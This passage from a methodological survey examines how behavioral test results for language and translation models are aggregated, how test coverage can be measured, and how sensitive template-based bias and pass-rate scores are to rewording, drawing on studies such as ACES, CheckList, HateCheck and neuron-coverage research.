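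The same study shows how much G depends on the held-out half. For hate speech, Luz de Araujo and Roth paired HateCheck with two sets of real tweets. When prompted with a plain task description, ChatGPT had a G of 23.53 with one set and 38.63 with the other. The smallest Flan-T5 model had a G of 0.00 with both. Its F1 score for hateful tweets was probably zero, in which case no pass rate on HateCheck could have changed its G.

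In reading comprehension, ChatGPT had a G of 14.39 when given a plain description, while a Flan-T5 model with 250 million parameters reached 75.37. Adding worked examples raised ChatGPT's score to 64.17. Exact match counts an answer as wrong if it contains a single extra word, so the low score probably came more from wordy answers than from poor reading. A user who saw only the G of 14.39 might have rejected ChatGPT for a fault that a few examples largely fixed.

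They caution that good scores on a suite may not carry over to real use, and that a model may not follow the instructions it is given.

### Weighting errors by how serious they are

BELUGA gives every functionality the same weight, which is hard to defend if some failures do more harm than others. Researchers in machine translation have tried weighting failures by seriousness. *ACES* (Amrhein et al., 2022) presents a large collection of tests for translation metrics, the programs that score translations automatically. Each example contains a good translation and an incorrect one, and the metric passes if it gives the good one the higher score. In one example, the month is November in the source and the reference translation, "Nov." in the good translation and "August" in the incorrect one.

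For each phenomenon they compute

τ = (passes − failures) / (passes + failures)

with ties counting as failures. This is a pass rate on a different scale, since τ equals twice the pass rate minus one. It runs from −1, when the metric always prefers the incorrect translation, to 1. They average τ over the phenomena in each of ten categories and then add up the categories with these weights:

| Weight | Categories |
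|---|---|
| 5 | addition, omission, mistranslation, overtranslation, undertranslation |
| 1 | untranslated text, text that should have stayed untranslated, real-world knowledge, wrong language |
| 0.1 | punctuation |

The total, the ACES-Score, can range from −29.1 to 29.1. The weights come from a scheme that other researchers recommended for human annotators marking major, minor and punctuation errors. Amrhein and colleagues decided which categories were major and which minor. They treat untranslated text as minor because software can detect it and an editor will easily spot it. They also treat real-world knowledge as minor because they did not expect the metrics of 2022 to include such knowledge and did not want to lower the scores too much for lacking it. This second reason concerns how hard the tests are rather than how much damage the errors do. A reader who disagrees with a weight can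 change it and recalculate the score, as defenders of explicit formulas want.

An explicit formula also lets readers catch mistakes. The formula printed in the paper omits undertranslation, but the stated maximum of 29.1 is only possible if that category is included. The same is true of the published score of −3.13 for BLEU, an old metric that counts matching strings of words. Without undertranslation, BLEU would score about 1.15.

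BLEU came last of 24 metrics. KG-BERTScore came first with 17.28, and a version of MetricX scored 17.17. The two differed greatly on untranslated text, where KG-BERTScore had a τ of −0.456 and MetricX 0.722, which correspond to pass rates of about 27% and 86%. MetricX is therefore the better choice for a system that sometimes copies the source sentence. It would also rank above KG-BERTScore if all ten categories counted equally.

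Amrhein and colleagues advise against strong claims about which metric is best or worst based on this score alone. They call the weighting "not ideal", since some phenomena within a category may be harder than others. They recommend using the score to check quickly whether a modification has changed a metric, before a closer analysis by category. Later users have been less cautious. *Remedy* (2025), which presents a new translation metric, adopts the ACES-Score as a "comprehensive assessment" and explains the weights as the relative impact of each type of error on translation quality. That explanation is only partly true, given the reason for the low weight on real-world knowledge. The paper's formula also omits undertranslation, although its text lists it.

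### Reporting several averages side by side

A team that can't justify one set of weights can publish more than one average. Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation*, did so for 11 German-to-English systems at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Their suite has about 5,500 test sentences for 107 phenomena in 14 categories. Rules written in advance decided most cases, and an annotator spent about 45 hours on the rest. For example, a system fails if it translates "Das Gericht gestern Abend war lecker" as "The court last night was delicious", because "Gericht" can mean a court or a dish and here it means a dish.

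They report a case average over all sentences, a functionality average over the 107 phenomena, and a capability average, which is the plain mean over the 14 categories. The choice of average changes which years show progress. Between 2018 and 2019, the best capability average rose from 81.0% to 87.4%, while the best case average fell from 84.1% to 83.0%. The leading system of 2018 was very good at verb tense and mood, which helped it more in the case average. Between 2019 and 2020, the case average improved significantly and the capability average did not. Whether translation improved from 2018 to 2019 therefore depends on whether the reader cares more about sentences or about categories, and readers given only one of the averages could not have seen this.

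The averages were still useful for choosing between systems. Avramidis and colleagues grouped the best system with all those that were not significantly worse, rather than relying on small differences, and two systems, Tohoku and Huoshan, stood out. Except for one system, the order by capability average also agreed closely with the order by BLEU on the conference's ordinary test set. This is some evidence that the average measures more than the peculiarities of the suite, though BLEU is a crude standard of comparison.

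The previous year's study, *Linguistic evaluation of German-English Machine Translation using a Test Suite* (2019), explains that one average assumes all sentences are equally important and the other assumes all categories are. It advises care in interpreting either average, because the sentences are artificial and not a sample of real text. It also warns that a score near 100% on some phenomenon may only mean that the sentences have become too easy, since Avramidis and colleagues designed the suite in 2017 to challenge the systems of that time.

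Later versions have harder sentences and stricter rules. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading systems on 465 sentences and required the quality expected in university courses for professional translators. It too reports all three averages, and it divides the systems into tiers. Four systems, including Google's Gemini, were in the top tier. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 were in a middle tier with scores from 89.4% to 91.9%, and the lowest tier began at 83.2%.

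The suite's order broadly matched the official WMT ranking, in which human judges marked errors in translations of ordinary texts, but there were large exceptions. Yandex's system was in the suite's top tier but somewhere between eighth and tenth in the official ranking. Shy-hunyuan-MT was in the suite's middle tier but second in the official ranking. Manakhimova and colleagues suggest that scores on the suite depend more on handling difficult spots precisely, while the official ranking depends more on fluency and coherence across a whole document. Someone choosing a system to translate contracts might therefore reasonably use a different ranking from someone translating novels.

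Small categories are a particular problem for a capability average. On verb semantics, the best system scored 100%, the worst scored 42.9%, and Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 both scored 71.4%. These scores are all multiples of one seventh, so the category may have had as few as seven sentences. If so, passing one more sentence would raise the capability average over the suite's 13 categories by 1.1 points, about five times as much as it would raise the case average.

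None of these teams has adopted a single number, and the conference doesn't ask for one. The call for test suites by WMT (2026) describes the suites as often producing "separate fine-grained results for each case", in contrast to generic quality scores.

### The case for standard categories

All these scores can be compared only within one suite. A capability average of 88% on one suite can't be compared with 80% on another if the suites divide language into different capabilities. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) surveyed diagnostic datasets for English, Arabic and Chinese and found no standard set of linguistic phenomena and no shared convention for naming them. They ask why the field has nothing like industry's ISO standards, and propose that linguists build a common hierarchy of phenomena so that researchers can compare a model's results across datasets.

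Comparing FraCaS with GLUE's diagnostic set shows how much an average depends on the categories. FraCaS, a set of 346 inference problems from 1996, has nine main categories. One of them is ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can supply from context. In GLUE's diagnostic set, ellipsis is one of eight subcategories within one of four main categories. A model that failed every example of ellipsis and got everything else right would average 88.9% over the main categories of FraCaS. On GLUE, the same model would get 96.9% if each example belonged to only one subcategory and the scores were averaged first over subcategories and then over main categories.

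A standard hierarchy would remove this kind of discrepancy, but it would not justify treating the result as a grade. AL Jallad and colleagues write that people should use a diagnostic dataset to locate a model's weaknesses, not as a test set for measuring performance. They also leave open how many examples each category needs. FraCaS has 80 problems on quantifiers and eight on verbs, so in an average over categories each verb problem counts ten times as much as each quantifier problem. Linguists would also have to agree on what to include. FraCaS has no separate category for world knowledge, because nearly every sentence requires some, while GLUE includes it in one of its four main categories.

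## The view that coverage must be measured before a pass rate is interpreted

Some researchers think we should ask what a suite leaves out before asking how to add up its results, because nobody can interpret "92% passed" without knowing what share of the relevant behavior the suite tested. Even if linguists agreed on a standard set of categories, it could leave out much of what a particular company needs from its model. An average over the nine categories of FraCaS, whatever their weights, contains no information about how a model handles anything outside them. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "poetry" benchmark that may never test haikus. They warn of "an illusion of competence" when a model fails on the parts of a skill that nobody tested.

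Dijkstra complained that testing a sample of inputs always leaves others untried. People who want to measure coverage accept this, but they think that the amount left untried matters and that testers can measure it. A high pass rate could then count in a model's favor, provided coverage was also high.

### What a pass rate implies at a given coverage

Suppose a suite represents a share q of the requests that a model will receive in use, and the model succeeds on a share p of those. Let r be its success rate on all the other requests. Its overall success rate is

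S = q·p + (1 − q)·r

Nobody has measured r, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in these two extremes gives

qp ≤ S ≤ qp + (1 − q)

If the suite represents 60% of use (q = 0.6) and the success rate in that share is 95% (p = 0.95), overall success lies between 0.57 and 0.97. The width of this range is 1 − q, or 0.40, regardless of p. If the developer fixes every failure in the tested share, p rises to 1 and the range moves to 0.60–1.00. If she instead extends the suite to represent 90% of use and p stays at 0.95, the range narrows to 0.855–0.955. To guarantee an overall success rate of at least 90% with p at 0.95, she would need a q of nearly 0.95.

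Comparisons between models are uncertain for the same reason. Suppose another model has a p of 0.85 on the same suite. It scores ten points lower on 60% of requests, which lowers its overall score by six points, but it is still better overall if it scores more than 15 points higher on the remaining 40%.

The bound depends on several assumptions. It treats every request as either a success or a failure and counts all requests equally, so a disastrous error counts the same as a trivial one. It also needs a value for q, which a developer can get only by comparing the suite with records of real use, and q will fall if users start asking for new things. The value of p, the success rate on real requests of the kinds tested, is usually the most doubtful. A pass rate on test cases is only a proxy for it, because a model may get "I didn't love the food" right and still misread a rambling complaint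 with the same negation. If the true p were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the bottom of the range would fall from 0.57 to 0.51.

The bound is too pessimistic in one respect, because few models that succeed on 95% of one set of requests will fail on every request outside it. Any evidence about r narrows the range, and BELUGA holds out functionalities to try to get some. A developer with good reason to think that r is between 0.5 and 0.9 could put overall success between 0.77 and 0.93.

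### Four quantities that people call coverage

Researchers use "coverage" for at least four different quantities. Only the quantity in the last row of this table is q in the formula.

| What testers count | As a share of | What 100% would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix cells that contain a test | All cells that apply to the task | How thorough the tests in each cell are |
| Functionalities with tests | A list that the designers wrote | Behaviors missing from the list |
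| Internal values that the tests activate | All such values in the model | Whether this activity has anything to do with failures |
| Requests of the kinds tested | All requests in real use | Rare requests with serious consequences |

Counting cells is easy but reveals little about how thorough the tests are. In the corner of the CheckList matrix shown earlier, six of the nine cells have a result, or six of six if we exclude those marked "not applicable". All the printed negation tests for sentiment belong in one cell. A tester who filled that cell only with sentences like "The food is not poor" would have counted negation as covered but missed BERT's trouble with negation at the end of a sentence.

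A list of functionalities is more detailed, but coverage measured against it depends on who wrote the list. HateCheck tests 29 of the 59 functionalities its designers considered, or 49%. If they had never thought of the other 30, the same suite would have had 100% coverage.

### How coverage depends on who writes the tests

The two-hour user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its bug counts, also measured how much testers leave out when nobody prompts them. The 18 participants, eight from industry and ten from universities, had all taken at least a graduate course in language processing or the equivalent. They tested a BERT model that judges whether two Quora questions are duplicates, and they wrote only minimum functionality tests. A third of them had no further guidance, a third had short descriptions of CheckList's capabilities, and a third had both the descriptions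 and the template software. The table gives the average per participant.

| | No guidance | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A serious bug here is one the participant rated as at least worth investigating and fixing. Most of the improvement came with the list of capabilities. Adding templates increased the number of cases per test about fortyfold but the number of serious bugs by only 0.7. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The number of cases in a suite is therefore a poor guide to its coverage. Templates may still have helped, since participants without them often tested the right area but missed the bugs there because their examples were too similar.

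The unaided participants tested robustness, vocabulary and taxonomy, and wrote a few tests of semantic roles. They left out the order of events and coreference, so a pass rate from any of their suites would have included none of this model's failures in those areas. The model failed 98.0% of cases in which one question said "before" and the other "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm, and 99.6% of cases that depended on whom "his" or "her" referred to.

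The count of capabilities somewhat favors the guided groups, because Ribeiro and colleagues later sorted the tests using the same list they had given those groups. An unaided participant would have got little credit for a good idea that was not on the list. The bug counts are better evidence. Participants rated the bugs they found, but someone who had written no tests rated them again and got nearly identical overall results.

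Even with the list, the average participant tested fewer than eight of the ten capabilities, and the list itself is incomplete. When Microsoft's sentiment team used CheckList, they proposed capabilities that the list did not include, such as handling texts of different lengths and sentiment that depends on what people expect, as in a complaint that there was no air conditioning. They also thought of hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implicit negation, as in "I wish it was good". A team that knows its customers can evidently add to a general list, but nobody knows how much was still missing after these additions.

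### Auditing what current benchmarks contain

Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied the same idea to the benchmarks that developers use for large language models. There are now so many benchmarks that it is often hard to find out what they already test, so Diddee and colleagues built a search tool. A user describes an intended use in ordinary language, and the tool retrieves relevant test items from more than 20 benchmark suites. If it finds only a narrow range of items, the user has reason to distrust the headline score for that use. The tool can also show when benchmarks that supposedly measure the same capability rank models differently.

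A benchmark's name is an unreliable guide to what it tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports an item-by-item audit that found many benchmarks contain substantial material on subjects their names and descriptions do not mention. General-purpose benchmarks also differed widely in their mix of subjects, although developers use all of them to summarize overall ability. Two models could therefore each score 92% on different general-purpose benchmarks even if only one of them was tested mostly on science.

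Coverage can also look good on one dimension and poor on another. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) covers 51 benchmarks made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages. For the languages labeled "Left-Behinds", however, translation accounts for 29% of the entries and sentiment or other classification for 25%, while coding, safety and instruction following account for 1% each. A good average score in one of these languages is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model will refuse a dangerous request in it.

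A count of cells shows similarly sparse coverage for models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tabulates 84 models against 133 benchmarks, and only 2,604 cells, or 23.3%, have a score. Most of these scores are for mathematics, coding, tool use, and knowledge. About four in five come from the model's own developer, who can choose which results to publish. The study's purpose is to predict the missing scores from the known ones. If such predictions are accurate, a low share of filled cells is less worrying, because the known scores are then evidence about r. The predictions can only be accurate for benchmarks that someone has run on at least some models, so they don't help with behavior that no benchmark tests.

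### Counting activity inside the model

All of these audits rely on a person's or a program's description of the test items. Another approach looks at what the items do inside the network, so the testing is no longer black-box. It is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage itself is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same lines of code, while the behavior depends on millions of learned numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If the tests bring four of a network's six neurons above the threshold, the coverage is 67%. The result depends heavily on the threshold. With a stricter one, only one neuron might count as active, and coverage would be 17%. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the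 complete test set of 10,000 images reached neuron coverage of between 57.7% and 83.6%.

Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, adapted the idea to transformers, the type of network used in BERT and most large language models. Each layer of a transformer computes a list of numbers for every word in the text, based partly on the other words. Other numbers, called attention weights, determine how much each word's list depends on each of the other words. The method measures coverage for both kinds of number. It divides the range of values that each number takes on training data into equal bins. A test suite covers a bin if at least one of its inputs produces a value in it. Coverage is the share of all bins that are covered, with a factor that sets how much the attention weights count.

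For texts of up to 128 words or word pieces, BERT has about 1.3 million of these numbers for individual words (128 × 768 × 13) and about 2.4 million attention weights for pairs of words. Sekhon and colleagues considered most of them irrelevant to any particular task, so they added the "mask" of the title, an extra layer in the model, and trained only that layer. It learned which words and pairs of words it could ignore with little change to the model's predictions. The measure counts activity only for the words and pairs that remain.

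Sekhon and colleagues used the measure to shorten CheckList suites. A program goes through the cases and discards any that does not increase coverage by at least a set threshold. For example, after "I liked the cabin crew", it discards "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft" because they activate the same attention bins, but it keeps "The customer service was exceptional". The researchers applied this filter to 23 sentiment tests, with 1,500 cases in the initial set, and tried ten thresholds.

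| Model | Average cut in suite size | Change in failure rate, best threshold | Change in failure rate, mean of ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.57% | +13.78 points | +1.55 points |
| RoBERTa | 62.95% | +7.29 points | −1.85 points |

They conclude that the filter removes more than 60% of cases on average while retaining failing tests, and so concentrates a suite's power to find faults. The suite does get smaller, which helps anyone who pays for each model call, but the concentration is less certain. The gains of 13.78 and 7.29 points come from choosing the best of ten thresholds separately for each test, after seeing the results. Averaged over the thresholds, the failure rate hardly changed for BERT and fell slightly for RoBERTa. If the filter removes 63% of the cases and the failure rate stays about the same, it also removes roughly 63% of the failing cases. This does no harm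 if the discarded failures have the same causes as the remaining ones, but that can't be determined from the failure rate.

Deleting cases at random would also leave the failure rate unchanged on average, and the best of ten random deletions would raise it. The filtering experiment doesn't include a comparison with random deletion. In another experiment in the same paper, Sekhon and colleagues added sentences to BERT's training data, and choosing them by coverage gave about the same accuracy as choosing the same number at random. Accuracy on film reviews was 90.41% with coverage and 90.45% with random choice. On Quora questions it was 91.03% with coverage and 90.96% with random choice.

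The mask also made little difference. Without it, the filter cut the BERT suites by 62.99% and changed the mean failure rate by 1.10 points.

A newer measure counts concepts instead of neurons. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to a concept. A concept's coverage in a benchmark is its total activation divided by the average for all concepts, so a value of 1 means average coverage. Its score for a set of benchmarks is its mean coverage across them, so a concept with a coverage of 2 in one benchmark and 0 in three others scores 0.5. A concept whose score is almost zero counts as missing. This measure is more useful in one way, because a developer can act on a missing concept but not on an empty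 bin in the ninth layer. As with neuron coverage, the main uncertainty is whether models fail more often where coverage is low.

### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

The largest body of evidence on neuron coverage is negative. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks that classify images or steer cars. They took standard methods for altering an image so that a network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. Better tests should cause more errors, but only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and errors, and 33 showed a negative one. Coverage was also negatively correlated with the naturalness of the images in 44 of 64 results.

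*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a related finding by Yan and colleagues, who retrained models on examples generated by a coverage-driven method. Coverage increased, but model quality did not improve accordingly.

These experiments do not directly refute Sekhon and colleagues, because they tested images rather than text. They also made coverage a target when generating new inputs, whereas the CheckList filter selects from sentences that people designed. Harel-Canada and colleagues object mainly to making coverage the objective, and do not call the measure useless. Still, after these results, anyone who proposes a neuron-based measure for text has to show that it predicts something.

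In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied whether test suites with higher code coverage detect more faults in five large Java programs. They assembled 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the developers' own tests. To measure effectiveness, they made thousands of copies of each program, each with one small change such as a reversed condition, and counted how many of these faulty copies each suite detected. Coverage and detection were highly correlated across all suites, but larger suites also cover more code and detect more faults. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was only low to moderate. For one program, Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero when size was held constant. They concluded that low coverage helps developers find under-tested parts of a program, but that high coverage does not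 show that a suite is effective.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, later criticized this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that comparing random suites of a fixed size can make a strong relationship look weak. In one example, 23 of 6,068 available tests detected a real fault, so a random suite containing a tenth of the tests detected it 91% of the time. With so little variation between suites, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.56.

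Chen and colleagues proposed a fairer comparison, in which a program builds a suite by picking tests one at a time for the coverage each adds, and that suite is compared with a random one of the same size. Over 231 real faults, the suites chosen for coverage detected more than the random ones. But when Chen and colleagues reduced a large suite that detected a fault to a smaller one with the same coverage, much of the ability to detect the fault was lost. The CheckList filter reduces a suite in almost the same way, using bins instead of lines of code, so a developer who uses it to save money should keep the full suite and run it occasionally.

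### Testing in proportion to expected use

None of these internal measures yields q, because a neuron that no test activates may also be one that no user's request would activate. Engineers of telephone software based their tests on real use. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define an operational profile as a list of the inputs a program receives, with their relative frequencies. The tester selects cases in proportion to these frequencies, records how long the program runs between failures, and continues until the failure rate is acceptably low with the desired confidence. If the selection is strictly random, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate customers later experience.

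Slides by Musa (1999) include part of a profile for a telephone system. Two common kinds of call, both without a pager, have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.17, and fax calls have 0.15. A suite of 1,000 cases allocated by this profile would contain 180, 170 and 150 of them. Together these make up half of the profile, so a suite that tested only them would have a q of 0.5, and with a p of 0.95 the bound puts overall success between 0.475 and 0.975. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) points out that allocating cases this way helps if a team has to stop testing early, because the operations people use most will have received the most testing.

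A behavioral suite is very different from a sample of this kind. Its designers choose cases they expect to be difficult, and they write as many for a rare construction as for a common one. Musa and Ackerman discuss a milder version of this practice, in which testers avoid repeating similar cases to find faults sooner. They correct for it with a compression factor, which is two in their example, so they expect half as many failures per hour in use as in testing. Nobody has an equivalent factor for CheckList, and a single factor would hardly be enough, because the suite overrepresents some kinds of input far more than others.

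An operational profile can be wrong. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) reports that when a Bell Labs team tested a large industrial system in a trial with users, the measured reliability differed from what the team had expected, and it attributes this to differences in the operational profile. The risk is greater for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users can type anything and change their habits within weeks. A chatbot also has no list of operations like a telephone system's, so someone has to decide how to divide up requests in ordinary language, which again raises the problem of who writes the list.

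If one request in 10,000 comes from a person in a medical emergency, a suite of 10,000 cases sampled in proportion to ordinary use will contain only about one such request. Musa and Ackerman recommend classifying failures by severity, which allows a separate, stricter target for the worst ones. A team that follows this advice needs a targeted suite for emergencies as well as a sample of ordinary use, and should report the two results separately.

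### What would show that a coverage measure works

A coverage measure helps interpret pass rates if it predicts failures that testers have not yet found. Any such measure sets goals for a test suite, such as including a case of some functionality or activating some bin. Chen and colleagues offer a way to start checking how well a measure predicts failures. For a known fault and a given goal, they calculate the share of tests meeting the goal that also detect the fault. If two tests meet the goal and one detects the fault, the value is 0.5. They then take the fault's highest value across all goals. If this value is close to 1 for most faults, testers who satisfy every goal will probably find most faults.

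This calculation could mislead with millions of bins, because some bin will be active in only one failing test by chance and get a perfect score of 1. Researchers would have to select promising bins using one set of tests and faults, then confirm them on another. The problem is much smaller with a list of 29 functionalities.

In a stronger trial, researchers could first collect faults that several groups of testers had found in one model and set them aside. They could then build many suites of equal size from a common pool of cases, some with high coverage by the measure in question and others chosen at random. If the high-coverage suites revealed clearly more of those faults, that would be some reason to trust the measure. The measure would also have to outperform a simple count of capabilities, which takes almost no effort. In CheckList's user study, higher counts went together with many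 more serious bugs found.

The most convincing evidence would come from deployed systems. A team with a long record of customer complaints, like Microsoft's sentiment team, could calculate coverage for an old version of its benchmarks and check whether the failures customers later reported were concentrated where coverage had been low. It would have to adjust for how much each feature is used, because people report more failures in the features they use most. The team could also check the bound by having people grade the system's responses to a random sample of real requests. If the success rate fell outside the range from qp to qp + (1 − q) by more than sampling error could explain, that would mean the team had misjudged q or that its test cases did not represent real requests well.

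## How much results change when the templates are reworded

A pass rate can indicate success on real requests only if it would stay about the same when the tester reworded the cases. A developer who reports 92% for negation from a single template may have measured only how the model handles one sentence pattern. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from tests for social bias, which rely heavily on templates because a tester can swap "he" for "she" without changing the rest of the sentence.

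### Rewording four tests of social bias

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) manually reworded templates that earlier researchers had used to measure bias. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive, added an exclamation mark, replaced words with synonyms or added a phrase. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the rewordings and voted on which to keep. The researchers then ran the old and new templates on RoBERTa, which they had trained further for three of the four tasks.

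The seven original sentiment analysis templates, such as "The situation makes {PERSON} feel {EMOTION}", test whether the model rates a sentence about a man as more positive than the same sentence about a woman. A significance test classifies each template's result as higher scores for men, higher scores for women, or no significant difference. Six of the original templates showed higher scores for men and one showed no significant difference. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 changed the result. Nine removed the original difference, three introduced a difference where there had been none, and one reversed the direction of the difference.

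The overall finding of bias was fairly steady despite these 13 changes. Scores were still higher for men in 28 of the 40 rewordings and higher for women in only one, so a tester who ran all 40 would have reached the same general conclusion as one who ran the original seven templates. A verdict can also change after a tiny shift in scores if the original result was close to the significance threshold. But a tester with only one template would have had about a one in three chance of getting a different verdict after rewording it.

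The second task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The test's designers generated about 2 million sentence pairs from a single template. For example, "A nurse bought a car" neither implies nor rules out "A woman bought a car", so the right answer is always neutral. With the original template, the model chose neutral 11.4 percentage points less often when the second sentence had a female word than when it had a male one. When both sentences were in the passive ("A car was bought by a nurse"), it chose neutral 17.5 points more often for the female words. Nobody could have found this reversal using the 2 million pairs, because they all had the same grammar.

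The difference averaged 2.8 points over the three rewordings, which Seshadri and colleagues report as a 75% reduction. That description is misleading because the average is small mainly due to positive and negative results cancelling out. The standard deviation of the results was 17.1 points.

The third task was detecting toxic comments, with five original templates and 43 rewordings. One measure adds up the absolute differences between the false positive rate for sentences naming each group and the overall rate. The rewordings lowered this total from 7.69 to 5.78, while the equivalent total for false negatives more than doubled, from 1.22 to 2.77. Both totals depend almost entirely on one template, which supplied 72,000 of about 75,700 sentences. On the template "Being {IDENTITY} is {ADJ}", the total was originally larger for false positives (3.71) than for false negatives (1.91). Rewording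 reversed this, giving 1.66 for false positives and 3.42 for false negatives.

The largest changes came in the fourth task, where RoBERTa fills in a missing word. The original template is "{TARGET} is {ATTRIBUTE}", and the measure is the share of traits that the model associates more with male words than with female ones. For positive traits, the original template gave 21.7%. The share rose to 66.5% when "is" became "was" and fell to 6.1% with "can be described as". The four rewordings averaged 52.5%, so at least one of the other two was above 68%.

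The percentage for negative traits moved in the same direction, from 21.1% to 71.0% with one rewording and 2.7% with another. The wording therefore seems to have affected the model's general preference for male words more than which traits it linked with men. The measure includes a correction meant to remove that preference, but a tester who used only one template would have had no reason to suspect that the correction was not working.

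### From bias measures to pass rates

These are measures of bias, and pass rates may be more stable. A bias measure is often the difference between two results, so a small change in either can double it or reverse its sign. If a model passes 80% of cases about men and 78% of cases about women, and a rewording changes these to 79% and 80%, the difference reverses even though neither pass rate has moved by more than two points.

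The inference result, however, does apply to pass rates. Neutral is always the right answer in that task, so the share of neutral answers is a pass rate. When the sentences became passive, the gap between the pass rates for female and male words moved by 28.9 points, from −11.4 to 17.5, so at least one of the two rates must have changed by more than 14 points.

Direct evidence on pass rates comes from MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*. They tested two models that classify social media posts by whether the writer reports a harmful effect of a medicine. BioRedditBERT was trained on medical texts and health discussions, while XLM-RoBERTa had no special medical training. On held-out tweets, their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.698 and 0.700.

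Some of the templates test whether a model can follow the order of events, since a drug can't have caused a symptom that came first. In sentences that gave the order with a word like "before", such as "Before having acid reflux, I was put on zoloft", BioRedditBERT recognized 48% of the harmful effects and XLM-RoBERTa 25%. When the sentence gave one time, as in "3 months ago I started being treated with zoloft", and then reported a new symptom, they recognized 90% and 80%. A suite with only one of these wordings would have suggested either that neither model could follow the order of events or that both were good at it, depending on which wording it used.

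Pass rates also varied between templates within every test except one, which covered side effects that may be welcome or unwelcome, such as weight loss. On that test, both models labeled 96% of cases as harmful, although half were not. As with invariance tests, a model that nearly always gives the same answer can look stable without having the skill being tested.

The words that fill the blanks matter too. One of the two BERT models in HateCheck scored 39.5% on reclaimed slurs overall, but its score on individual slurs ranged from 0% to 100%. It scored 89.5% on one slur for which the other three systems got every case wrong. The second BERT model scored 73.3% on a slur for which the first scored 0%, so which of the two seems better at recognizing reclaimed slurs depends on the slur the tester inserts.

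Röttger and colleagues also ran the same 421 sentences with each of seven group names. The first BERT model classified 34.9% correctly when the group was women and between 69.1% and 73.9% for the other groups. Perspective classified between 79.6% and 80.8% correctly for all seven. Changing the group name affected one model's results much more than the other's, so testers have to measure the effect of a suite's wording separately for each model.

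### Studies of newer models

RoBERTa dates from 2019, and the sentiment model that Seshadri and her colleagues tested had learned the task from only about 1,200 examples, so a current model might be much less sensitive to wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight large language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 200 statements of stereotypes. The researchers asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, using five wordings that differed far less than the rewordings in the RoBERTa study. Two of the five were "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?"

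A model's score is the share of statements it agrees with, which is a failure rate if the expected answer is always no. Across the five wordings, the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores ranged from 5 points for GPT-OSS 20B to 14 points for LLaMA-3 70B. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt on different occasions. To check this, Gan and colleagues sent the same prompt three times for each of 320 sampled combinations. The answer changed in 6.3% of them, compared with an average of 10.5% across the possible sets of three different wordings. So about 60% of the apparent effect of wording on individual answers would have occurred without any rewording.

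The remaining 4.25-point difference has a 95% interval of 0.97 to 7.47, but the interval includes zero if the calculation accounts for the small sample of eight models. For individual models, rewording produced between 8.25 points fewer and 15 points more changes than repetition. Random changes partly cancel out over 200 statements, so repetition probably explains less of the 5-to-14-point differences in overall scores.

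A larger change in format can affect whether a model answers at all. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) studied decision models, which give a probability for each answer on a list instead of writing text. They asked two commercial models to rate the average intelligence of the residents of 500 places from 0.0 to 9.9, and checked whether the ratings were lower where infant mortality was higher. They also tried four rewordings: a new introduction, plainer descriptions of the topic, a scale from 1 to 5, and a reversed scale on which 0.0 was the highest rating.

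Given only the coordinates of each place, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 10% of the original questions. It refused almost none when the topic was "How smart the people who live here are", and 61% when the scale was reversed. The other model, Jev-1.14, did not refuse under any wording.

These refusals can distort a score even when the remaining answers barely change. The study's bias score multiplies the correlation with infant mortality by the spread of the ratings and by the square of the share of questions answered. Calculated from the published figures, GPT-6 Luna's score is about −0.039 with the original wording and −0.010 with the reversed scale. The correlation was nearly the same in both versions (−0.48 and −0.49), but the score shrank by almost three quarters because the model answered fewer questions. A pass rate that leaves out refusals can also mislead, because after the rewording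 it would describe only 39% of the cases.

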